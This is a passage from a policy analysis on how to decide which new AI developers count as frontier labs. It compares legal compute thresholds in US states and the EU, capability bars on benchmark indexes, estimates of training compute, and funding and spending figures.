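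In New York and Illinois, the lab must file its disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates the model there. If all the training takes place in California, the lab can file as late as the August release. If some of its engineers work on the model from an office in New York, the lab should file there by March. Illinois requires a framework from 1 January 2028, but the lab will already have one to comply with California law. The audit duty also begins on 1 January 2028, because that is later than 90 days from 1 March 2027.

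In Europe, the lab is in the same position as the start-up. It should notify the Commission by 15 March and have the systemic-risk measures ready when it puts the model on the European market in August.

So with the same model, the start-up stays in the lower American tier for years while the lab enters the upper tier at once, even if the start-up has more money to spend on AI. The rule on affiliates still has a good reason behind it, because without it any large technology company could avoid the heavier duties by moving its model development into a subsidiary with no sales. The rule also means that the start-up would join the upper tier immediately if the electronics company bought a controlling stake in it.

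If the lab had trained its model with only 5 × 10^25 FLOP, it would have no duties under the three states' frontier laws, regardless of its parent's billions, but the European presumption would still apply. How well either compute figure tracks what a model can do is a separate question.

### Room for a federal law

Congress had not passed similar legislation when Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315. He said that Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling", WTTW News reported in *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). The states still wrote their laws with a federal law in mind, and how a federal law defines a covered developer could matter a good deal to new developers.

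SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress covered only companies above a revenue floor and barred states from regulating the rest, the start-up would lose even its lighter duties. If Congress instead used compute alone, the start-up could face the same federal duties as the electronics company's lab. A federal definition could also affect California's own definitions, which the state reviews each year and which must align with the federal one as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

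A federal law that left the state Acts standing would have a smaller effect. California and New York may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. Illinois can accept federal compliance for its whole Act, but only if the federal rules also require equivalent independent audits. In each state, a developer that chooses the federal route and then breaks the federal rule also violates state law.

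## How close to the best models must a newcomer's model be?

A sensible minimum is for a newcomer's model to beat the best model from a year earlier. A limit in months works better than a place in the top ten or a fixed number of points, because a rival's new release can't suddenly disqualify a company. On one widely used index, Moonshot and DeepSeek met this standard in early December 2026. Thinking Machines had met it for only 12 weeks, and Mistral fell well short.

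### Rank, points or months

The three kinds of bar are easiest to compare on the same data. Epoch AI's table, with data from 1 September 2026, lists scores for most leading models on its Capabilities Index. The index gives more weight to the benchmarks that are most informative about capability. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

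A rank bar might require a place in the top ten, but how strict that is depends heavily on whether the list-keeper ranks models or companies. In the September table, the top ten models came from only four companies: five from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and one each from Moonshot and Google. The tenth model was 5 points behind the leader. Ranking companies by their best model instead puts Thinking Machines, an American start-up, in tenth place, 12 points behind the leader.

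A company's rank doesn't change when the leaders pull further ahead. If OpenAI and Anthropic doubled their lead, the company in tenth place would still be tenth. But it does fall when a stronger competitor enters. One more company scoring above 150.2 would have moved Thinking Machines from tenth to eleventh, even though its model would have been just as good.

A points bar has the opposite weakness. Suppose a list admits any company with a model within ten points of the best one. On 1 September, Claude Fable 5 led the table with 162.5, and eight companies would have qualified. Z.ai would have missed by half a point. Two days later, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167. That would have raised the bar to 157 and removed Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta from the list. Google and Moonshot would have stayed on it by less than a point.

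A points bar also gets stricter when progress speeds up. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem step by step before answering) appeared. The best non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year. A company that stays nine months behind the leaders would have trailed by 4.5 points at the old pace and trails by 10.5 at the new one. The ten-point rule would now exclude it, even though it is still only nine months behind. New entrants don't affect a points bar unless one of them takes the lead.

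If the threshold is set in months, the company that is nine months behind passes at either pace of progress, and any number of others can pass too. But when progress is fast, companies can pass with a larger shortfall in capability. A 12-month lag meant a gap of 6 points at the old pace and means a gap of 14 now.

The rule becomes stricter when progress at the leading labs slows. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, and a year later it would have set the 12-month bar at 126.2. At that point, Claude 3 Opus was the only model in the table above the bar, at 126.5. Google, a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, had no scored model above GPT-4 until Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024. A bar defined in months can therefore briefly exclude a company that clearly belongs on a frontier list, so whoever keeps the list needs some discretion in slow periods.

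### The 12-month rule on a real index

The Frontier Model Forum's 12-month rule doesn't specify a benchmark. This section uses the Epoch Capabilities Index as a stand-in, but the Forum could reach a different result with other tests.

On 3 September 2026 the best model at least 12 months old was GPT-5, which scored 150.0. GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points higher. When Epoch AI launched the index, it noted that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the METR time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model completes half the time. If that still holds, a model that only just passed could handle tasks about a tenth as long as those GPT-6 Astra could.

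By 4 December the bar had risen to 153.1, Gemini 3 Pro's score. In an edition of the index from May, it scored 153.45. Anyone can work out most of the coming year's bars, because the models that will set them are already on the market.

| Bar applies from | Model that sets it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2026 | o3-pro | 147.5 |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| 7 October 2026 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 |
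| 18 November 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 |
| 11 December 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
| 5 February 2027 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 |
| 5 March 2027 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 |
| 23 April 2027 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 |
| 9 June 2027 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |

This advance notice helps newcomers. A company that plans to release a model in June 2027 can already aim for a score of about 162.5, though the exact figure will move a little as Epoch AI adds results. The threshold will rise by 12.5 points in ten months, so a model that passes comfortably in August may fail the following spring.

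The Forum's phrase "widely deployed" is open to some dispute. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and the premium GPT-5.2 Pro on the same day. If a list-keeper decides that GPT-5.2 Pro was never widely deployed, the December bar is 153.3 rather than 155.1.

### Where recent entrants stand

The September table has scores for five of the six newcomers considered here: Moonshot (the Chinese start-up behind the Kimi models), DeepSeek, Z.ai, Thinking Machines and Mistral. The lag below is the time between each model's release and that of the first closed model (one without public weights) to score at least as high.

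| Developer and its best-scoring model | Score (90% interval) | Lag at release | Passes on 3 September 2026? | Passes on 4 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) | 4.4 months | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 (153.5–157.2) | 6.2 months | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.2 | 152.0 (150.2–154.0) | 6.9 months | Yes | No |
| Thinking Machines, Inkling-Small | 150.2 (147.2–151.9) | 9.2 months | Yes | No |
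| Mistral, Medium 3.5 | 142.5 (139.7–145.3) | 16.3 months | No | No |

Moonshot's result is the most secure, because Kimi K3 stays above the bar until March 2027 even if the company releases nothing else. DeepSeek's model is 0.1 points above the bar that applies from 11 December, which is far less than the uncertainty in either score.

A newcomer can pass and soon afterwards fail, as Thinking Machines did. When it released Inkling and Inkling-Small on 15 July 2026, the bar was 147.5 and both models were above it. On 7 August GPT-5 raised the bar to 150.0, which Inkling missed and Inkling-Small cleared by 0.2 points. On 7 October Inkling-Small failed too. A list updated daily would have included the company for 12 weeks, on a margin always smaller than the measurement error.

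Z.ai and Mistral have released newer models, GLM-5.3 and Mistral Large 4, that aren't in the September table. Z.ai needs only a one-point improvement to clear the early December bar, so GLM-5.3 could well put it back above that bar. Mistral would need to improve by more than ten points.

Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, has no score in the table. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it scores a model, so a missing score is not evidence that a newcomer's model is weak. It may only mean that too few people have tested the model.

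Xiaomi does appear on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines about ten tests with fixed weights. In the June 2026 version, a test of professional work tasks counted for 20% and a test of command-line work for 16% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In October, the forecasting company FutureSearch recorded scores from version 4.3.2. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46, the top five models scored between 54 and 58, and Thinking Machines' Inkling and Inkling-Small scored 25 and 26. Thinking Machines is well behind on both indexes, but its deficit looks far worse on this one because the scales are different.

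Thinking Machines has since released Inkling 2 Mini, which scored only 20, according to Artificial Analysis in November. The model's selling point is how much it achieves for its small size, so the low score doesn't mean the company has become less capable.

A model's lag in months can also depend on which index is used. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates lags from version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, while the leading model scored 60. On the Epoch index, GLM-5.2's lag is 6.9 months. Z.ai would pass a 12-month rule on either index, but it would pass a six-month rule only on the Artificial Analysis index.

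A minimum score on the Artificial Analysis index would also need to specify the index version. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 on 1 September 2026, the highest score Artificial Analysis had measured. Eight days later, after the index changed version, the same model was tied for first place with 53. A list of frontier labs that required 60 points would then have had no members.

### How far open-weight models trail

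Most of these newcomers publish the weights of their main models, so estimates of the gap between open and closed models help show how generous a bar measured in months is. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. In October 2025 it put the gap at three months and about 7 points.

Open models are probably more than four months behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models* used 17 benchmarks, eight of them private (their test data isn't publicly accessible). For each benchmark, the analysis set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model the first open model crossed each one. For example, DeepSeek's R1 matched several scores that OpenAI's o1-preview had reached 4.3 months earlier, and each match counted as a gap of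 4.3 months. The current gap was roughly 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones.

This method only counts gaps that an open model has already closed, so the average leaves out any large jump by a closed model that no open model has matched yet. The data are also uneven, since few benchmarks have results for every important model. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of the initial judgments about which comparisons were fair. Still, the public and private tests showed the same trend even though they had no benchmark in common. In both, the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since then.

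All of these estimates are below 12 months, so the company with the best open-weight model should pass the Frontier Model Forum's test. For companies with weaker models, the result can depend on which estimate is used. A newcomer three months behind the best open-weight model would be seven months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's estimate and would pass easily. On the private benchmarks, it would be 11–13 months behind and might fail.

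A single figure for the gap between open and closed models also hides which capabilities the open models have matched, as Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*. An open model could match the leaders at coding, be a year behind them at long office tasks, and still get a respectable average.

### Why a newcomer's score can mislead

The first scores for a new model usually come from the company that made it, which can choose the tests. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* reports that the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. On the Epoch index the two models are about level, with Opus 4.8 ahead by 0.4 points. Moonshot's results were flattering but not absurd, since Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third at its launch. Epoch AI limits the effect of such selection by running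 its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which report results whether they are good or bad.

Another problem is training on the test. If benchmark questions get into a model's training data, the model can learn the answers without learning the skill. A developer can also keep adjusting a model until its score on a particular test goes up. *How far behind are open models* suggests that open-weight developers do some of both, because their models do worse on private tests. It also acknowledges that hosting problems could explain the worse results. People who run private tests on Chinese models often send their questions to outside hosting companies rather than to the developer, and a badly configured host can make an open model perform worse than it should.

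New tests avoid this problem for a while because nobody has had time to train on them. On *DAYJOB*, Surge AI's benchmark of tax work, Kimi K3, Mistral Large 4 and Qwen 3.8 Max scored 0%, and GLM-5.3 scored 0.4%. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored only 10.8%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 4.8%. These results are a reason to test the newcomers further but not to exclude them, because a test that nearly every model fails can't measure how far apart the models are, and because Surge AI sells data and evaluations to AI developers.

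A newcomer can also copy a stronger model through distillation. It sends the leader's model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that Anthropic built safeguards against distillation into Claude Fable 5, alongside those for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. These safeguards suggest a general concern about distillation, but they don't show that any particular newcomer has done it.

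Whether copying matters depends on what the list of frontier labs is for. A safety law should count a model's score in full, because a criminal can use a copied skill as well as any other. The same score is weaker evidence for a research dataset that tries to identify who is advancing the technology, because a company that got close to the frontier by imitation may be unable to go any further on its own.

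Finally, the measured gap depends on how testers handle refusals. When Claude Fable 5's safety filter flags a question, a tester using the API gets a refusal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that the tester can then mark the task as failed or pass the question to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis chose the second option, and Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of tasks. Marking refusals as failures lowers the leader's score and makes a newcomer with few safeguards seem closer than it is.

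The amount of computation a model may use on each question can matter even more. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 57 at its highest effort setting and 43 at its lowest. Xiaomi's best model scored 46 in October, which is higher than GPT-6 Astra's score at the lowest setting. A newcomer can therefore truthfully claim to beat a rival by comparing its own model at its best setting with the rival's at its lowest.

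Even with a fixed set-up, scores shift when the compilers add data. Meta's Muse Spark was 1.7 points above Gemini 3 Pro in the May edition of the Epoch index and half a point below it in the September edition, although neither model had changed. Whoever keeps the list should treat any newcomer whose model scores within about two points of the bar as undecided. It would be better to retest the model on unpublished questions, at its highest effort setting, than to admit or reject the newcomer on so small a difference.

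### Should one dangerous skill be enough?

A model can have a modest general score and still be very good at something dangerous. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) despite being very capable in their own field. It also publishes a separate Cyber ECI, which can cover models that have no general score.

Cybersecurity is the best-documented case. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. One of them, GLM-5.2, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. AISI also ran longer simulated attacks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only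 as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. In 2025 open-weight models had trailed by 6–10 months on similar tests.

Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research put the lag in offensive cyber skills at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 at 6–7 months behind the closed frontier.

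The argument for counting such a model is that the harm it can do doesn't depend on its average score. Software makers sometimes publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working one-click attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. A criminal who wants these attacks doesn't need the model to do well in chemistry or law. GLM-5.3 is also an open-weight model, so Z.ai, its developer, can't ban people who misuse it, and AISI notes that anyone can remove the safeguards.

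The Frontier Model Forum's definition allows this answer, since it accepts high-risk capability assessments as an alternative to ordinary benchmarks. But even within one dangerous field, the result depends on the test. On 4 December 2026, GLM-5.2 was one point short of the general bar. On AISI's short cyber tasks it matched a model only ten months old, so it would probably have passed. On the longer attacks it only equalled Opus 4.5, which was by then just over a year old, and the rule requires a model to do better than that.

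The argument against counting a company for one skill is that a frontier list is meant for general-purpose models near the best available, and a single strong skill doesn't make a model one of them. If a high score in any dangerous field is enough, every additional field gives a company another chance to qualify, sometimes by luck. A small security firm that fine-tunes an open model to find software flaws could join OpenAI on the list and face duties designed for a much larger company. The evidence is also limited, because AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and AISI says its results support no conclusions about other capabilities.

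A rolling bar is also a poor measure of danger, since a model that drops below it can do as much damage as before. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes an alternative called a capability threshold, which is a specific ability that would make a model unacceptably risky without safeguards. This kind of threshold doesn't change when a better model comes out.

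The case for counting the dangerous skill is stronger in a law meant to prevent serious harm, if the law names the skill and applies only the duties that address it. A scorecard or dataset of leading developers can leave the company out and record its cyber score separately.

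## Does training compute identify a new frontier lab?

A training run above 10^26 FLOP is good evidence that a company is a frontier lab, but a smaller run is only weak evidence that it isn't. DeepSeek's R1 matched several of OpenAI's scores within five months, and its base model took only a third of the European compute threshold to train. Someone keeping a list of frontier labs can therefore use compute to decide which newcomers to examine first, but not which to leave out.

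### Why list-keepers use it

Training compute is a single number that is available before any benchmark score. It is also comparable across companies, and auditors can check it after training, as Epoch AI notes in an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team. Toner and Fist, drawing on a series of workshops on regulating frontier AI, add that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers, because the largest runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

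Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute in two ways, both covered in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the length of the training run and the chips' actual processing speed. The parameter method uses the size of the model and the amount of training data. Outsiders can apply either method without the company's help if the inputs are public, but many developers keep them secret.

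Even supporters of compute thresholds want other evidence. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute as a first filter to identify models that regulators should hear about and test. The test results would determine which precautions are appropriate. California's expert report also advises against relying on compute alone.

### Calculating training compute

The usual approximation for a language model is

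C = 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the way training works. To process a token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

"Active" matters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for any one token. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

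6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Thinking Machines' Inkling has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active (Willison, 2026, *Inkling*). Each training token therefore takes about 2.5 × 10^11 operations. A model of this size needs about 41 trillion tokens to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and about 407 trillion to reach the American threshold of 10^26. Thinking Machines used 45 trillion, which gives 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the European threshold and about a ninth of the American one. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP and wrongly place the company above the American threshold.

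A model with so few active parameters is unlikely ever to reach 10^26 FLOP through pretraining, the initial stage in which it learns to predict tokens. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cites an estimate that the world's stock of suitable text is around 300 trillion tokens. Developers can reuse text or add images, audio and video, as Thinking Machines did, so this isn't an absolute limit. But a company that wants to cross the American threshold would normally build a larger model. With Inkling's 45 trillion tokens, that model would need about 370 billion active parameters.

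Inkling-Small has only 12 billion active parameters. It would reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP only if Thinking Machines had trained it on 139 trillion tokens, about three times as many as it used for Inkling. Yet Inkling-Small scores slightly higher than Inkling on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so someone who looked only at training compute would have picked the wrong model as the company's best.

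### What the formula misses

The formula covers pretraining, which accounted for 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, according to Epoch AI. Developers now get much of their progress from other uses of compute.

One of these is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training software rewards the successful attempts. DeepSeek used it to turn V3 into R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. This took about a fifth as much compute as V3's pretraining and raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%. The total is still only 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so a much better model can be far below 10^25 FLOP even when its compute is counted accurately.

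The omission is likely to matter more for newer models. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that compute for training models to reason was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reported that xAI said it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. American state laws do count this compute.

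A newcomer can also benefit from compute that another company paid for. Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early post-training data for Inkling. The 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP figure doesn't include the compute Moonshot used to build Kimi K2.5 or the compute used to generate the data. Generating synthetic data for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, took about 25% as much compute as pretraining, although Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case.

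Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, can save even more compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. The formula counts only the compute used to train the imitator, although what the imitator can learn depends largely on the original.

Finally, training compute doesn't account for how a model is used. GPT-6 Astra's score depends heavily on its effort setting, and access to a web browser or a programming environment can also make a model much more capable.

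Caputo argues that if such methods replaced ever larger pretraining runs as the main source of progress, many more companies could produce frontier models, and regulators could no longer rely on watching a few big spenders. He wrote when pretraining seemed to be reaching its limits, a premise that looks weaker after Kimi K3. Bank of America analysts took that model as proof that large-scale pretraining can still bring big gains, according to Tom's Hardware. But his worry about the number of companies doesn't depend on that premise, because cheaper ways to improve a model help newcomers even if pretraining still works.

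### Which operations should count?

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute proposes counting only the operations that shaped the final model, and counting them equally whatever their numerical precision. Developers would leave out calculations that they repeat only to save memory, because these don't make the model more capable. They would also leave out compute spent on versions of the model that they later discard. If a product combines several models that were never trained together, such as a chat model and a safety filter, each model would have its own total.

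The opposing view is that such a count leaves out too much of what makes a model capable. The article by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy writers cites the compute used for synthetic data, for teacher models in distillation, and for reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning. The EU AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, did not.

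Counting more kinds of compute would not necessarily measure capability better. Researchers don't know how much each kind contributes, so adding them as if they were equal could make the total harder to interpret. A wider count would also require companies to keep records of many small experiments.

How to count training compute depends partly on whether the list is of models or companies. Suppose a newcomer trains three versions of a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP each and releases the best one. Under the Forum's rules the total is 6 × 10^25 FLOP, although the three runs together used 1.8 × 10^26. The smaller figure is a better measure of the released model, since the discarded versions aren't part of it, but the larger one is more informative about the company, which had the resources for three large runs and presumably learned something from the two failures. Anyone compiling a list of frontier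 labs should therefore consider both figures.

Toner and Fist warn that strict rules would encourage creative accounting by developers, much as Americans split up large bank transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. An AI company could describe a huge run as an experiment, distil the result into a smaller model and report only the smaller model's compute. California's definition makes this harder because it covers any developer that has trained a model above the threshold, even if the developer never releases that model.

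The method used to estimate training compute can affect the result as much as the choice of what to include. For a first estimate, the Forum accepts chip time multiplied by the chip's peak speed. In one set of cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach only 15–35% of their peak in pretraining and 5–20% in reinforcement learning. If chips run at 25% of their peak, the rough method gives four times the true figure, and a company that had used 3 × 10^25 FLOP would appear to be over the American threshold. The rough method is acceptable for a first screen if someone does the more precise calculation before the company goes on a list.

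### Has any model passed 10^26 FLOP?

*What is California's AI safety law?*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, is almost certainly wrong that no current model meets California's threshold and that 10^26 is "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. If it were right, the American definition would cover no developers.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 3, and classes this estimate as high-precision. Grok 3 would be below the threshold only if the true figure were less than a quarter of the estimate. The model came out in February 2025, seven months before California's governor signed the law.

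Grok 4 provides a second check. Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It puts the training at 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would come to almost 9 × 10^26 FLOP at peak speed. The total would be under 10^26 only if the chips averaged less than about 11% of their peak, which is possible if reinforcement learning was very inefficient and took up much of the time. These calculations rely on statements from xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague, so the totals could be well off.

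The claim about "several orders of magnitude" is wrong even without xAI's figures. Training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, based on its parameter count and dataset size. The American threshold is 2.6 times as high, a difference of less than half an order of magnitude. The Brookings commentary gives no compute data for its claim. It also says that about five to eight companies currently fall under the law, which would be impossible if none of them had trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold.

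### Figures for recent entrants

Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries and ends around mid-2025. It includes models from several companies that were newcomers at the time. The table adds two results from the formula, which cover only pretraining.

| Developer and model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, high precision | Yes | Yes |
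| Z.ai, GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, low precision | Yes | No |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, low precision | Yes | No |
| Aramco, Metabrain AI | 1.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, low precision | Probably | No |
| Thinking Machines, Inkling | 1.1 × 10^25 | Formula | Narrowly | No |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Formula | No | No |

Aramco, the Saudi oil company, is probably above the European training-compute threshold, while DeepSeek is well below it. Few people would count Aramco as a frontier lab but not DeepSeek. Epoch AI's list also includes the video generators Sora and Veo, which were trained with a lot of compute but may not count as general-purpose models.

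The list has nothing from Moonshot or Xiaomi. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out too late to be included, and its reported size of 2.8 trillion parameters isn't enough to estimate its training compute, because the formula needs the number of active parameters and the number of tokens. The figures for Z.ai, Mistral and DeepSeek are for models they have since replaced, so they don't show how much compute went into the newer ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has more recent data on computing capacity, but only for five of the largest frontier developers.

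When a company publishes too little, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. The estimate for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold, while the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. Both companies had got more capability out of their compute than the method predicts, so efficient newcomers are especially likely to get inflated estimates.

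A compute estimate derived from a benchmark score isn't separate evidence of a company's position. If a list requires both a high benchmark score and a large amount of compute, using such an estimate means counting the score twice.

A company with little compute can still count as a frontier lab. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a single year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 still passed the 12-month capability bar in September 2026. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* recounts that the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in July that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", and that Moonshot released Kimi K3 within days. Kimi K3 was still behind the best American models, so SemiAnalysis may have been right about the absolute frontier, but Moonshot was close enough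 to qualify for most frontier lists.

A low compute figure can be misleading even for an established lab. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Its list gives a low-precision estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5. If that is about right, GPT-5 was below the American threshold too, although it was the standard that newcomers had to beat a year later.

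### A fixed number or a moving one?

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold annually, in about 17 months the largest run will be ten times a threshold set at the size of today's largest. Price is already a weak barrier, since Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, or roughly $100 million per 10^26 FLOP.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will cross each threshold. They projected total AI compute, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their central case, and assigned 30–40% of it to training released models. They then divided that share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017–2023. They also examined a relative threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. The table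 gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^25 FLOP, total by the end of the year | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP, total by the end of the year | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest run | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

These are counts of models, and one company can account for several. They also don't show how many models a law will cover. Kumar and Manning note that some models will be available only in China and that the status of image and video generators under the EU rules is unclear. But companies that substantially modify existing models could add to the total.

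The forecast matches the observed numbers for 2020–2023, but this is a fairly easy test because Kumar and Manning built it using data from those years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a similar median of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Its scenarios range from 10 to 80, so neither forecast is precise enough for a regulator to decide how many staff to hire. Under both forecasts, 10^26 FLOP will likely stop identifying a small group of leaders before the end of the decade.

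A relative threshold keeps the number of new models it covers fairly steady, but it requires knowing the size of the largest training run. Developers often don't disclose this, and one secret run could make the official figure wrong. A single enormous run would also raise the threshold for every other developer at once. To make the rule predictable, Kumar and Manning suggest that the regulator set the threshold every three months, based on the largest model at that point. A company planning a run longer than that would still have to guess what the threshold will be when the run finishes.

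Anyone who sets a relative threshold must also choose how wide to make it. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* uses a top-ten rule, which was still a top-five rule in April 2025. For 2028, Kumar and Manning forecast 8 new models within about a factor of 3 of the largest training run, and 23 within a factor of 32.

A relative threshold would still miss efficient newcomers. The largest known training run is Grok 4, so a threshold of a tenth of the largest run would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Of the six developers in the table of entrants, only xAI would pass.

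## What do funding, revenue and spending show about a new lab?

Funding shows that a company can afford to attempt a frontier model, not that it has built one. Safe Superintelligence has raised at least $2 billion, and probably about $8 billion, without releasing anything. A company's yearly spending on AI research is a better guide to what it is doing, but outsiders rarely know the figure.

### Four figures that people confuse

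Capital raised is the total that investors have put into a company since it began. Valuation is the price of the whole company, worked out from what investors paid for their share. Revenue is what customers pay in a year. Spending on AI research and development (R&D) is what the company pays in a year for the staff, data and compute it uses to build models.

Valuations are easy to misread because reporters quote them in two ways. Bloomberg's *Murati's Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) values Thinking Machines Lab at $10 billion, while Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* gives $12 billion for the same funding round. Both are right, because $10 billion was the company's value before the investment and $12 billion includes the $2 billion that investors put in. A list with an $11 billion threshold would include or exclude the company depending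 on which figure the compiler used.

Valuations also move with the market, so they can fall even when a lab's models have not become worse. *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reports that OpenAI first sought $1.5 trillion in its latest round and settled for $1.25 trillion as investors cooled on AI companies.

A lab's funding total can leave out a large part of its resources. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, reports that compute typically takes well over half of a new lab's spending. Some labs get part of their compute directly from a partner, and the funding total doesn't include it unless someone puts a price on it. Alphabet, for example, is supplying the first year of compute for Discovery Loop, a start-up founded by Jeff Dean and other researchers from Google.

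| Measure | What it helps predict | When outsiders learn it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital raised | Whether the company can pay for large training runs in the next few years | Often before its first model | The company and its investors; journalists, through unnamed sources |
| Valuation | What investors expect the company to be worth later | When it sells shares | The company and the investors in that round |
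| Revenue | Whether it can carry on without new investors | After it has a product | Auditors and tax authorities; the public, if it is listed on a stock exchange |
| Yearly AI R&D spending | Whether it is trying to build large models now | Often never, if it is private | Auditors, or a regulator that can demand the accounts |

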